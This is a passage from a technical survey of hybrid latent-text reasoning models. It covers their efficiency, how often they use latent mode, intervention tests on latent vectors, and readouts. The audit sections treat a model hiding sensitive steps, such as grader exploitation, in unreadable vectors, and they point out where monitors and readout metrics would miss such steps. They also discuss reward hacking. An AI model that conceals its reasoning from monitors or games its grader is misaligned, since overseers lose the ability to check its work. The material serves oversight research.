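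SwiReasoning has fared better. Yu and colleagues' retest found gains on two newer models, although one was only 0.2 points.

Zhao and colleagues report that HyRea uses far fewer tokens than ordinary text reasoning on mathematics, with equal or better accuracy. However, Papernotes' summary gives conflicting token counts, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

The trained systems are all much smaller than frontier models, but Zou and colleagues compare HybridAgent with much larger models. Their 8-billion-parameter agent scored 43.7% on GAIA, against 41.7% for Kimi K3 and 37.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. They say that the agent frameworks in the same comparison had equal access to tools, but they do not say that the larger models did. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 11.0% on WebWalker, which would be surprisingly low for a model that could search the web. On Humanity's Last Exam, which depends more on knowledge,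 it scored 29.0%, about twice HybridAgent's score. These comparisons probably show the value of tools and search training more than that of latent reasoning.

The press report about OpenAI's Astra doesn't show how the same model would perform if it wrote out all its reasoning, even if its architecture hides some reasoning.

### Accuracy at equal cost

The most useful experiment would train a hybrid reasoner and a text-only model from the same base, with the same data and the same rewards, including a bonus for short answers, then compare their accuracy at several limits on total steps. Without the same bonus for both, the hybrid could appear efficient simply because the text model had not been trained to be brief. None of the trained systems has been tested this way.

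SwiReasoning comes closest to it, since Shi and colleagues measured accuracy across a range of token budgets. They summarise the results as accuracy per token, relative to ordinary text reasoning at its most accurate:

$$E = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}/\ell}{\mathrm{Acc}^*_{\text{text}}/\ell^*_{\text{text}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens, and the stars mark the budget at which text reasoning does best. Averaged over budgets, SwiReasoning's efficiency was 57% to 79% higher than text reasoning's, depending on the model. A method can have high efficiency by this measure despite low accuracy. If text reasoning gets 90% right with 5,000 tokens, a method that gets 45% right with 1,000 tokens has an efficiency of 2.5.

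Some of SwiReasoning's advantage on small budgets probably comes from its cap on switches, which forces an early answer. A developer could also force early answers from a model that reasons only in ordinary text.

HybridAgent provides the best evidence among the trained systems. On mathematics at 14 billion parameters, it was about as accurate as a text agent with the same kind of training and took nearly as many steps. At 8 billion parameters, it was probably slightly more accurate with about a fifth fewer steps. It also appears to be better and more efficient at search and tool use, but those results come from one team, and the text agents used for comparison may have been trained with a different reward.

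Compared with a text model without reinforcement learning, VITAL takes fewer than half as many steps on mathematics but scores about three points lower on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well a text model would do if it learned to answer in the same hundred steps. SWITCH gives no clear reason to prefer latent mode for accuracy or efficiency, since text was at least as accurate on MATH-500 and nearly all of SWITCH's own reasoning was still text.

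Reasoning more in hidden vectors therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate or faster. On present evidence, the case for a hybrid reasoner is strongest for long tasks that use tools and weakest for mathematics, where researchers have tested it most.

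## Recording which steps the trained model takes in latent mode

A developer can tell from the reward which mode training could favor, but has to run the trained model on a fixed set of questions to learn when it uses each mode. The developer logs every entry into and exit from latent mode, computes the share of steps that are latent, and tags each step by its content. The latent share under each tag can then be compared with the overall share. If 37% of all steps are latent but 52% of the steps about the grader are, the model takes that kind of step in latent mode unusually often, though the comparison doesn't explain why.

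### What to log and how to count it

For each generation step, developers should log the question, the position in the answer, the mode, and how close the model came to choosing the other mode. The opening token's probability measures this closeness in SWITCH and HybridAgent, and the gate measures it in VITAL. Developers should also save the latent vectors, since some ways of tagging a latent step need them. They have to keep the questions, sampling temperature and minimum span length the same between checkpoints, or a change in settings could look like a change in how the model switches modes.

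The overall latent share $s$ and the share $s_k$ for steps with tag $k$ are

$$s = \frac{n_{\text{latent}}}{n_{\text{latent}} + n_{\text{text}}}, \qquad s_k = \frac{n_{\text{latent},k}}{n_{\text{latent},k} + n_{\text{text},k}}$$

Published figures often use other units. Yang and colleagues report the share of problems on which SWITCH opened at least one latent span, which was 58% on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning. Its latent share is far smaller. Correct answers that used latent mode averaged 7.43 latent steps and 1,197 visible tokens, so about 0.6% of their steps were latent. (None of the four groups in that breakdown averages more than 1,805 visible tokens, so they can't come from the same outputs as the reported overall average of 1,919. The share is below 1% either way.)

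Zou and colleagues count HybridAgent's latent steps. In their broader averages, the latent share was 29% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500 and AIME, the 8-billion-parameter model took 170 latent steps and wrote 302 text tokens per problem, a latent share of 36%. The 14-billion-parameter model took 183 latent steps and wrote 284 text tokens, a latent share of 39%.

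The share of steps a model takes in latent mode can differ from the share of its reasoning that is hidden. The two are close for HybridAgent, which learned from examples with one latent step for each hidden token. VITAL's examples instead use one latent step for each run of dropped tokens. If a ten-token passage keeps two tokens, it can contain at most three latent steps alongside them, so at most 60% of its steps are latent even though 80% of the text is missing. Comparing the two models' latent shares would therefore make VITAL seem to hide less of its reasoning than it does.

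### How reinforcement learning changed the shares

In SWITCH's logged run, the share of MATH-500 problems on which the model used a latent span fell from 81% after supervised training to 67% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, 62% after 600 and 58% after 800. The share fell even though the reward included a bonus for latent mode. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to pick the problems on which latent mode helps.

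Yang and colleagues evaluated the model at step 800 but continued training to step 1,964. After about step 1,200, the share climbed to 100% and the number of latent spans per problem rose from about 1 to about 13, while the average reward drifted down. Whether reinforcement learning made SWITCH use latent mode less or more therefore depends on which training step is measured. Yang and colleagues call the later changes reward hacking, but a model that exploits its reward should earn more of it. Unstable training would explain these changes at least as well.

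Whether latent reasoning declined before step 800 also depends on whether spans are counted per problem or per token of visible text. On the training questions, latent spans dropped from about 1.5 to about 1 per problem, but visible text shrank from about 2,900 to about 1,900 tokens, so the rate stayed at roughly one span per 1,900 tokens. On MATH-500 the rate probably did fall, since the answers there got longer.

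By contrast, HybridAgent's 14-billion-parameter model shifted steadily towards latent mode over training, although its reward had no term for either mode. It also called tools more often. HRPO has no latent steps to count, but Yue and colleagues found that the weight on its latent part also rose.

A chemistry model shows a stronger version of the same shift. In *LatentChem*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that always takes latent steps first and can then write out reasoning before it answers. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded format, validity and correctness, but not brevity. After this training, the model stopped writing out its reasoning on most tasks. It went from its latent steps to the answer with only a single full stop or colon in between. When Ye and colleagues allowed it fewer than six latent steps, the written reasoning came back.

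A text-only model trained with the same reward kept writing out its reasoning, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the change. But written reasoning may have been of little use for these tasks. Before reinforcement learning, a version trained to answer directly had a higher success rate on all six molecule-optimisation tasks than one trained to reason in text first. A reward for correctness would tend to remove unhelpful text, so the result may not carry over to mathematics, where written reasoning clearly helps.

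### An audit by turn and difficulty

*Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a published routing audit. The paper's search agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, chooses once per turn whether to take four latent steps or write a chain-of-thought, and then writes a search query or an answer. The table gives the share of turns in latent mode before and after reinforcement learning, with the final accuracy on each set of questions.

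| Question set | Accuracy | Latent turns before | Latent turns after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 69% | 91% |
| NQ | 46.8% | 84% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | 42.8% | 85% | 84% |
| 2Wiki | 39.6% | 75% | 75% |
| Bamboogle | 38.4% | 68% | 59% |
| MuSiQue | 18.4% | 88% | 83% |

Jung and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to write more on harder questions. This fits five of the six sets, but MuSiQue, by far the hardest, stayed at 83% latent. They also say the first turn always contains the most written reasoning, which they attribute to planning. This holds for every set except Bamboogle, where 75% of first turns were latent, compared with 39% of second turns.

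The reward could have produced much of this pattern by itself. If $f$ is the share of latent turns, a right answer earns an extra $0.3f$ and a wrong one loses $0.3f$. Suppose the mode has no effect on accuracy, $p$. The average reward for latent turns is then

$$0.3f\,p - 0.3f\,(1-p) = 0.3f\,(2p - 1)$$

This is positive only when the agent is right more than half the time. TriviaQA is the only dataset where it is, and the latent share rose most there. On the other datasets the latent share fell or stayed level, except for a small rise on NQ, where accuracy is just below half. An agent trained on this reward would learn to reason in text on hard questions even if doing so didn't help it answer them.

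### Why SWITCH and HybridAgent may have moved apart

Nobody has tested why latent use fell in SWITCH and rose in HybridAgent, and the systems differ in too many ways for anyone to identify the cause from their logs. The training labels may explain the difference. SWITCH started by hiding uncertain passages, while HybridAgent mostly hid confident ones. If latent steps lose some detail, hiding an uncertain passage would lead to more wrong answers than hiding a confident one, so training with a reward for correctness would remove more of the uncertain hidden spans. A developer could test this by training SWITCH to hide confident passages instead and changing nothing else. If the labels are responsible, latent use should stop falling.

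The bonus may also contribute to the fall. The version in SWITCH's appendix penalises wrong answers in latent mode, as Jung and colleagues' reward does, and so discourages the model from using latent mode on hard questions. Retraining once without the bonus and once with a bonus that never goes negative would show how much of the fall comes from the penalty.

HybridAgent's latent share might have risen because text sampling is random. During reinforcement learning, the model sampled words at a temperature of 1.0, which produces unlikely words fairly often. Latent steps involve no sampling, so a long latent span avoids that risk and may earn more reward for this reason alone. Latent spans would have helped SWITCH less, because it sampled at 0.5 and its spans lasted only four steps. If this explanation is right, HybridAgent's latent share should rise less when training uses a lower temperature.

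HybridAgent's prompt instructs the model to use latent mode for planning, recalling, restating and routine checking. The rise may also be partly due to the model getting better at following this instruction. Removing the instruction from both training stages would be a simple test.

If a developer could run only one experiment, the best choice would be to train the same base model under each of the two labelling rules, with and without the bonus. That takes four training runs and tests the two explanations that bear most directly on how training affects when the model switches modes.

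### SWITCH decides at single positions

Auditing latent steps by their content makes sense only if the switch depends on what is happening at that point in the answer. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving SWITCH worked solutions up to a chosen position and measuring the probability it assigned to the token that opens a latent span. They compared positions that the labelling rule had marked as the start of a span with other positions chosen at random.

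| Position | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Marked start of a span | 0.847 | 0.480 |
| One token earlier | 0.013 | 0.0097 |
| Random other position | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Before reinforcement learning, the opening token was therefore about 280 times as probable at a marked position as at a random one, and afterward about 240 times. Yang and colleagues describe the gap as roughly four orders of magnitude, but their figures put it between two and three. The most informative row, for one token earlier, shows that the model rarely switches even slightly too soon.

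Reinforcement learning did not change where the model switches to latent mode, but it made the model much less certain about switching there. At marked positions, the average lead of the token that opens latent mode over the most likely alternative fell almost to zero. A small change in wording or further training could now reverse many of these switches, so it is useful to log probabilities as well as the switches themselves.

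Yang and colleagues also used a linear probe to look for the decision inside the network. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a learned weight and uses the sum to predict whether the next token will be the opening token. They used equal numbers of positions where the opening token did and did not come next, so guessing would be right half the time, and tested the probe on the fifth of the data held out from training.

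On the last layer, the probe was right 91.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and 88.4% after. A linear probe should do well there because the output matrix already computes the opening token's score as a weighted sum of the same hidden state. The results from lower layers are better evidence. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy was 53% in the 24th layer from the top, 68% in the 12th and 80% in the fourth, and it was similar afterwards. The decision seems to form over the upper layers before it reaches the output.

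Neither test shows what kind of content triggers a switch. The base model was uncertain at the marked positions, and many of them may also begin a new phrase, so the trained model could be responding to either. A stricter test would compare them with unmarked positions that have the same uncertainty and place in a sentence.

### Tagging steps that have no text

Written steps are fairly easy to tag. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) sorts them into eight types: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, handling uncertainty, combining results, checking, and giving the final answer. An auditor looking for sensitive steps would need extra tags for things like remarks about the grader or about what to keep from the user.

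Latent steps are the main difficulty because they contain no words to tag. The easiest solution is to tag each latent span by the text on either side of it. Anyone with a transcript that marks the spans can do this, and it may work tolerably for SWITCH, whose spans last four steps. HybridAgent's spans last between 16 and 256 steps, long enough for the reasoning to move to a topic that doesn't appear in the surrounding text. This method misses a sensitive step between two harmless sentences, which is the case an overseer worries about most.

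A readout can produce words for the latent span itself. HybridAgent's nearest-token readout of one span began, "First, I remember that there's a specific in in physics", which is broken English but enough to tag the span as recalling a fact. If the readout is less accurate on sensitive steps than on arithmetic, the tagging errors will depend on the type of step, which is what the auditor is trying to measure.

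The remaining option is a paired run in text. The auditor replays the answer up to the point where the model opened a latent span, bans the opening token, and tags what the model writes instead. Repeating this several times for each span would show how stable the tag is. The text is readable, but it shows what the model does when it has to write, which may differ from what it did in the vectors. When Zou and colleagues kept the 14-billion-parameter HybridAgent out of latent mode entirely, its MATH-500 score fell from 88.2% to 78.8%, so the two kinds of run aren't interchangeable. A model that had learned to hide a sensitive step might also leave it out of the forced text.

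I would trust none of these alone.

Agreement between the three methods is more informative, so an audit should tag a few hundred spans with each method and report how often the tags match.

VITAL offers a simpler kind of paired comparison. Zhou and colleagues found its preference for numbers over function words and punctuation by counting each kind of token in its text and in an ordinary chain-of-thought. If the two versions cover the same reasoning, the proportions give the share of each category that the model still writes:

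$$\text{share of } k \text{ written} = \text{share of all tokens written} \times \frac{\text{proportion of } k \text{ in the hybrid's text}}{\text{proportion of } k \text{ in the full text}}$$

Suppose a model writes 20% of the tokens in the full version. If numbers make up 60% of its text and 20% of the full version, it writes 60% of the numbers. If function words make up 6% of its text and 30% of the full version, it writes only 4% of them. VITAL's preference for numbers may come from its training labels. Running the same count on the labels, and on the model before and after reinforcement learning, would show whether the reward added to that preference.

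No published study appears to have tagged a hybrid reasoner's steps by sensitivity. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studies a related question, how well a monitor can detect reliance on hints in text models and latent models, but it compares whole models, not the steps within one answer.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor samples 2,000 generation steps from a hybrid reasoner's log and labels each one with the sentence or latent span it belongs to. The counts here are invented.

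| | Latent | Text | Total | Latent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive steps | 52 | 48 | 100 | 52% |
| Other steps | 688 | 1,212 | 1,900 | 36% |
| All steps | 740 | 1,260 | 2,000 | 37% |

The odds ratio compares the odds that a sensitive step is latent with the odds for any other step. A value of 1 means no difference:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{52 \times 1212}{48 \times 688} \approx 1.9$$

The standard error of its logarithm is

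$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{52} + \tfrac{1}{48} + \tfrac{1}{688} + \tfrac{1}{1212}} \approx 0.21$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.9. Taken at face value, the model is more likely to use latent mode for sensitive steps.

That interval assumes that the steps are independent. This is roughly true if the auditor draws one step from each of 2,000 answers, but not if the steps come from a few complete answers. A HybridAgent span can last 256 steps, so all 52 sensitive latent steps could come from a single decision to switch. If such clustering tripled the variance, the interval would run from about 0.95 to 3.8 and no longer exclude an odds ratio of 1. Resampling whole answers instead of single steps gives an interval that accounts for this clustering.

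Tagging errors matter even more, because sensitive steps are rare. If the readout wrongly tagged 2% of ordinary latent steps as sensitive, and the tags on written steps were all correct, about 14 of the 52 steps tagged as sensitive would be false positives. The odds ratio would fall to about 1.4, with an interval that includes 1. An auditor can estimate this error rate by hiding steps whose content is already known and running the readout on them.

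### Sensitive steps may also be harder

Even a reliable odds ratio of 1.9 would not show that the model conceals anything. Working out how to exploit a grader may be harder than ordinary arithmetic, and the model may switch to latent mode based on difficulty alone. The next table splits the same 2,000 steps by difficulty.

| | Sensitive steps in latent mode | Other steps in latent mode |
|---|---|---|
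| Hard | 48 of 80 (60%) | 462 of 770 (60%) |
| Easy | 4 of 20 (20%) | 226 of 1,130 (20%) |
| All | 52 of 100 (52%) | 688 of 1,900 (36%) |

At each level of difficulty, the model takes sensitive and other steps in latent mode at the same rate. The odds ratio of 1.9 arises only because 80% of the sensitive steps are hard, compared with 41% of the others.

This concern seems realistic given SWITCH's log. After reinforcement learning, SWITCH solved 67.8% of the problems on which it used latent mode and, judging by its overall score, about 79% of the rest. Latent mode may have caused some of the extra errors, but SWITCH probably also used it more on hard problems. If a model instead writes more on hard questions, as Jung and colleagues' agent mostly does, difficulty would distort the result in the other direction and could mask a real preference for hiding sensitive steps.

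The auditor therefore needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the mode, such as how often the model solves the question when it has to write out every step. If the odds ratio stays near 1.9 among steps of equal difficulty, something other than difficulty makes the model more likely to take sensitive steps in latent mode, possibly their topic or their place in the answer. For evidence of concealment, the auditor would need to find that the model takes the same step in latent mode when its text is monitored or penalized, and writes it out otherwise.

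## Testing whether the latent steps affect the answer

Researchers test whether latent steps affect a model's answers by interfering with the hidden vectors and checking whether the answers change. A log isn't enough to establish this, even if it records that the model took most of its sensitive steps in latent mode. The vectors might carry the reasoning, or they might be filler while the model reasons in the surrounding text.

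Researchers run the model as usual until it reaches a latent step, alter the vector that would have become the next input, and let the model continue. They do this over a set of problems and compare the accuracy with the unaltered model's. They have replaced vectors, added noise to them, shuffled them, cut latent spans short and blocked latent mode entirely.

A latent step gives the model a new input vector and an extra pass through its layers, during which it can attend to the question and everything it has written. Replacing the vector leaves the extra pass in place, so a model could benefit from latent mode without using what its latent vectors contain.

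### Random vectors in SWITCH

Yang and colleagues altered every latent step in SWITCH in one of three ways. They replaced the vector with zeros, replaced it with a random vector of the same size, or skipped the latent span as if the model had never opened it. They report accuracy on all of MATH-500 and on a subset of problems that the unaltered model solved using latent mode. The unaltered model's accuracy on that subset is 100% by definition.

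| Change | Accuracy on the subset | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 90.5% | 72% |
| Latent span skipped | 81.0% | 70% |
| Zero vector | 33.3% | 42% |

The model still solved nine in ten of the problems when a random vector of the same size replaced the original hidden state. This is strong evidence against Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the latent step does problem-specific work and that the answer depends on the exact hidden state. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to the original, so the two have only their size in common. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a vector "preserves local geometry", but it preserves almost nothing of the original's direction.

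Most of the loss from zeroing seems to come from the abnormal input rather than from the missing latent reasoning. The model's layers rescale each incoming vector to a standard size, which they can't do with a vector of zeros, so this input is unlike anything the model normally gets. Skipping the span removes the latent reasoning altogether and lowers the score by 19.0 points, compared with 66.7 for zeroing.

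The subset was also probably tiny. Yang and colleagues don't give its size, but losses of 66.7, 19.0 and 9.5 points match 14, 4 and 2 problems out of 21. Multiples of 21 would also fit, but the overall results suggest a small test. The three overall accuracies are even percentages, as are the shares of answers that changed after zeroing (48%) and skipping (26%). A test on 50 problems would always give even percentages, while a test on 500 would make all five even only about one time in 32. In the logged run, SWITCH solved 39% of MATH-500 using latent mode, which would be about 20 problems out of 50, close to 21.

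If so, the finding that skipping causes twice the loss of a random vector rests on four lost problems versus two. The 95% interval for the loss is about 5% to 42% for skipping and 1% to 30% for the random vector.

The choice of subset also exaggerates the losses. It contains only problems that the unaltered model got right, so a change can break answers but never fix them. The overall figures include both effects and, assuming there were 50 problems, cap the unaltered model's accuracy. With zeroed vectors, the model solved 21 problems, 7 in the subset and 14 outside it. Zeroing can't affect a problem on which the model never used latent mode, so the unaltered model solved at most 14 problems without latent mode. Adding the 21 problems in the subset gives at most 35 out of 50, or 70%, which is consistent with the logged run's 72.6% on all 500 problems.

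By these counts, neither the random vector nor skipping lowered overall accuracy. Skipping broke four correct answers and fixed at least four wrong ones. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think SWITCH's latent vectors carry much of its reasoning. A larger test would be easy to run, because the model's public release page, LARK-Lab's *SWITCH Phase3 GRPO LoRA Qwen3 8B*, provides the weights and names the analysis script. Running all 500 problems would give a subset of about 200, enough to measure the loss from a random vector to within about 4 points.

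### Does the first latent step do the work?

Yang and colleagues also conclude that the useful computation happens in the first latent step. Their evidence is that from that step onwards the model is almost certain to close the span, and that only the first step's high-scoring tokens include words related to the problem, such as "angle" for a trigonometry question.

A model that is ready to leave latent mode may still use what the remaining steps add to its context. If only the first step affected the answer, a span of one step should be enough. SWITCH was much less accurate without its minimum span length, but that comparison used different checkpoints, so it doesn't settle the question either.

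All three of Yang and colleagues' changes affected every latent step at once, so they can't show which step matters. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) changes one step at a time in Coconut and in CODI, a related method that trains a model to reach a similar internal state with and without written reasoning. For SWITCH, an auditor could replace the first vector and replay the recorded versions of the other three, then replay the first and replace the other three. Without the replay, changing the first vector would also alter every later one.

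### Replacing HybridAgent's vectors

Zou and colleagues tested HybridAgent more thoroughly, also on MATH-500. They measured the size of each change as

$$d = \frac{\lVert v' - v \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the original vector and $v'$ the altered one.

| Change | $d$ | 8B accuracy | 14B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Nearest word's embedding | 0.2 | 82.6% | 87.2% |
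| Latent mode blocked | – | 80.4% | 78.8% |
| Vectors shuffled within each span | 0.8 | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| Noise half the vector's size | 0.5 | 72.6% | 75.0% |
| Spans cut to one step | – | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| Noise twice the vector's size | 2.0 | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Average latent vector | 1.0 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Vectors from another problem | 1.4 | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Random words' embeddings | 1.6 | 41.2% | 44.6% |

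The vectors from another problem give the best test of whether content matters. They are normal HybridAgent vectors, so abnormal input is a much weaker explanation for a drop in accuracy than it was for SWITCH's zeros. Accuracy fell by about 40 points at both sizes, which is good evidence that the model uses what its latent vectors contain.

The 40 points still overstate how much the latent steps contribute, because the model did far better with latent mode blocked, when it had no latent vectors, than with another problem's vectors. Those vectors evidently mislead the model, much as pasting another problem's working into a written solution would.

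Zou and colleagues also note that large noise did less harm than another problem's vectors, even though it moved the vectors further. They infer that content matters more than the size of the change. This is reasonable, but the comparison is uneven because adding noise leaves the original vector in the sum. After noise of twice its size, the altered vector typically has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+2^2} \approx 0.45$ with the original. Swapping in another problem's vectors may keep almost nothing of the original, since the distance in the table matches the $d = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ expected between two unrelated vectors of equal size. Replacing each vector with a random one of equal size, as in the SWITCH test, would have been a fairer comparison.

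Using the average vector removes information about the particular problem without adding information about a different one. This lowered the score by about 30 points, though some of the drop may come from giving the model the same input at every step, which wouldn't happen in normal use.

Replacing each latent vector with its nearest word tests whether the vector carries more information than that word. In HybridAgent, this replacement lowered performance by only 2.0 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.0 at 14 billion, so the latent spans seem to work much like sequences of unwritten words.

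Shuffling the steps in a span, which keeps their content but destroys their order, lowered the score by between 11 and 12 points. Cutting each span to one step lowered it slightly more, so HybridAgent clearly uses more than its first step, unlike SWITCH as Yang and colleagues describe it. Some of this drop must come from interrupting a span that the model had started, because the score fell less when the model never started one.

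Zhou and colleagues tested VITAL's latent steps only by adding noise. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter version lost less accuracy than Coconut did. They suggest that the written tokens between VITAL's latent steps correct errors, but the loss could also be smaller because VITAL's answers depend less on the latent vectors.

### What blocking latent mode measures

Blocking latent mode lowered HybridAgent's accuracy by 4.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 9.4 at 14 billion. It would be easy to take these figures as the benefit of latent reasoning. But a model that has done much of its reasoning in vectors throughout training may have become worse at doing without them. Comparing it with a text agent trained on the same questions separates the two effects:

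$$A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{blocked}} = (A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{text}}) + (A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{blocked}})$$

The first bracket is the benefit of having latent mode, and the second is the loss from depending on it. The text agents that Zou and colleagues trained with GRPO scored 82.0% and 87.4%, which gives

$$\text{8B:}\quad 4.2 = 2.6 + 1.6 \qquad\qquad \text{14B:}\quad 9.4 = 0.8 + 8.6$$

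At 14 billion parameters, the hybrid was barely more accurate than the text agent when it could use latent mode, but much less accurate when it couldn't. Nearly all of the accuracy it lost without latent mode therefore came from its dependence on that mode. At 8 billion parameters, the differences are too small to tell whether the benefit of latent mode or the dependence on it is larger.

### Coconut and CODI often don't need their latent steps

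Experiments on Coconut and CODI show the same difference between depending on latent steps and benefiting from them. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* tested versions built on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which normally take six latent steps. It ended latent mode early, after zero to five steps, and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did after six.

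On two sets of logic problems, latent models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent steps. On the same problems, text models needed between 47% and 98% of their written steps before their answers settled. On arithmetic word problems, every latent model needed at least some of its steps.

The study then trained models that could answer directly, reason in text or reason in latent mode, all from the same data. On the logic problems, latent mode was within 0.4 points of answering directly. Any advantage over models trained without worked solutions therefore probably came from the training, not from the latent steps. The arithmetic results were mixed:

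| Model | Latent mode compared with answering directly | Latent mode compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 points | −19.2 points |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | +0.9 points | −29.3 points |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +5.9 points | −3.5 points |
| CODI, Llama 1B | −2.4 points | −19.9 points |

Only CODI on GPT-2 gained much from its latent steps. The models in the early-stopping test needed latent steps for arithmetic, but they had never learned to answer without them. A model trained both ways usually did about as well when it answered directly. Training in three modes at once may have weakened the latent mode, so the table doesn't show that latent steps are useless for arithmetic.

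*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that changing Coconut's latent vectors had little effect on its reasoning. The paper describes the vectors as placeholders and suggests that Coconut's gains may come from shortcuts in the training data.

SWITCH's results look more like Coconut's than HybridAgent's. Only HybridAgent was trained to match a particular word's embedding at each latent step, which probably explains why the content of its vectors matters so much. It also uses latent mode far more than SWITCH does, so interfering with the vectors affects more of its reasoning. Training HybridAgent without the word targets would show which difference is responsible.

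### Designing a better test

Replacement vectors should resemble the ones they replace. The best source is the same model at the same point in a latent span, working on another problem of similar type and difficulty. An auditor should also try vectors from a reworded version of the same problem. If the model relies on the vectors' content, swapping these in should do little harm. But even changes that look harmless can disrupt a model. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that changes of style in written reasoning, not just errors, can make it harder for a model to recover.

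The test should also cover every problem, including those the unaltered model got wrong. If a change breaks $b$ correct answers and fixes $c$ wrong ones out of $n$ problems, the change in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{c - b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

With 50 problems, where four answers change from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, the 95% margin on the change in accuracy is about 11 points either way. With 500 problems and the same rate of changes, the margin is about 3.5 points. That would be enough to detect the losses from shuffling HybridAgent's vectors, but not the loss from replacing them with their nearest words.

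Researchers should run the same test on a text-only model trained on the same data, replacing a stretch of its written reasoning with the working from another problem. This would show how much damage to expect when a model certainly uses its reasoning. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether a 40-point loss is large.

Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. The experiments on SWITCH, HybridAgent and VITAL all use mathematics problems and models of at most 14 billion parameters. If a model used a latent span to consider whether it was being tested, replacing the vectors might not change its answer to an algebra question. An auditor concerned with sensitive steps would need to give the model tasks in which it can misbehave, such as one with a grader it could exploit, and measure how often it misbehaves with and without its own latent vectors.

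## Reading latent steps with decoders and probes

Interfering with latent vectors can show that a model depends on them, but an overseer also wants to know what they contain. A readout turns each vector into words or a score. The table gives invented outputs from five kinds of readout for one latent step in the baker problem, as the model works out 4 × 12.

| Readout | Output for one latent step |
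|---|---|
| Nearest word embedding | "48" |
| Logit lens | "48", "12", "=", "rolls" |
| Decoder trained with the model | 4 × 12 = 48 |
| Natural language autoencoder | A short description of a word problem in which a product is about to appear |
| Probe for thoughts about the grader | 0.02 |

The first four produce text that someone still has to interpret. A probe scores only one property, which its developer has to choose in advance.

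### Nearest words in HybridAgent

HybridAgent uses a comparison to determine when to leave latent mode. The same comparison finds the nearest word for each latent vector $z$, and these words form a line of text. Zou and colleagues can read the vectors this way because supervised training pulled each one towards the embedding of the word it replaced. SWITCH and Coconut do not train their vectors to match word embeddings, so the vectors need not resemble any word.

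The quality of the readout varies. In the published mathematics example, it looks much like ordinary written working. In an example about Wien's displacement law, it gives "the's distance law" and calls the physicist William instead of Wilhelm. An overseer could recognise the topic from this readout but shouldn't rely on the names.

Zou and colleagues measure the quality of the readout in two ways, using latent spans from 200 questions. Readability is the average similarity between each vector in a span $b$ and its nearest word:

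$$\mathrm{Read}(b) = \frac{1}{L_b}\sum_{t=1}^{L_b} \max_{v}\ \cos\big(z_{b,t},\, \mathrm{Emb}(v)\big)$$

Here $L_b$ is the number of latent steps, and a score of 1 means that every vector points exactly along some token's embedding. They count a span as more readable than noise if its score is higher than the average for 2,000 random vectors. This is a low bar because, with about 150,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's best match would have a similarity of only about 0.07 if the embeddings pointed in random directions.

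HybridAgent probably scores far above that. In the replacement test on MATH-500, swapping each vector for its nearest word, scaled to the same length, moved it by an average of 0.2 times its length. For two vectors of equal length, that distance corresponds to a similarity of

$$\cos = 1 - \frac{d^2}{2} = 1 - \frac{0.2^2}{2} = 0.98$$

About 4% of the vector's squared length therefore lies outside the word's direction and could carry information the readout misses. The small loss of accuracy in that test suggests this remainder matters little for mathematics, but it might matter more for other kinds of reasoning.

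A high readability score mostly confirms that training achieved its goal, since the training loss rewarded the same similarity. The second measure, context specificity, is more independent. It compares the content words in the readout, $P$, with those in the question that produced it, $q$, and with those in other questions from the same task, $q'$:

$$\mathrm{Spec} = \frac{J(P, q)}{\text{average of } J(P, q')}, \qquad J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

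If the readout and its question share 3 of their 20 distinct words, $J$ is 0.15. If the average overlap with other questions is 0.03, the specificity is 5. Any score above 1 means that the readout overlaps more with its own question than with other questions on average.

This measure favours spans that repeat the question. A span that read "the checker only sees the last line" would probably share no words with an algebra problem and score zero. Zou and colleagues plot only positive scores, on a logarithmic axis, so the plot would omit this span. An overseer looking for sensitive steps would most want to read the lowest-scoring spans.

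Zou and colleagues also see a commercial use for the readout. The provider would keep the adapter private, so it could monitor all the latent steps but users couldn't read them. Outside auditors would then depend on the provider for access.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which Hao and colleagues used on Coconut, lists the tokens that the output matrix, $W$, scores highest for a latent vector. In hidden-state recurrence, this vector is the hidden state the model would have used to choose its next word, so the lens shows what the model might have written at that step in text mode. The lens needs no training and works on models whose vectors don't resemble input embeddings.

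Decoding latent steps can recover a model's real working, but *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* found that simple decoding rules do so less often when the answer is wrong. The decoding may still be sound in these cases, because a wrong answer may come from different working. Even so, tests on correct answers overstate how much an overseer would learn by decoding the steps behind a model's mistakes.

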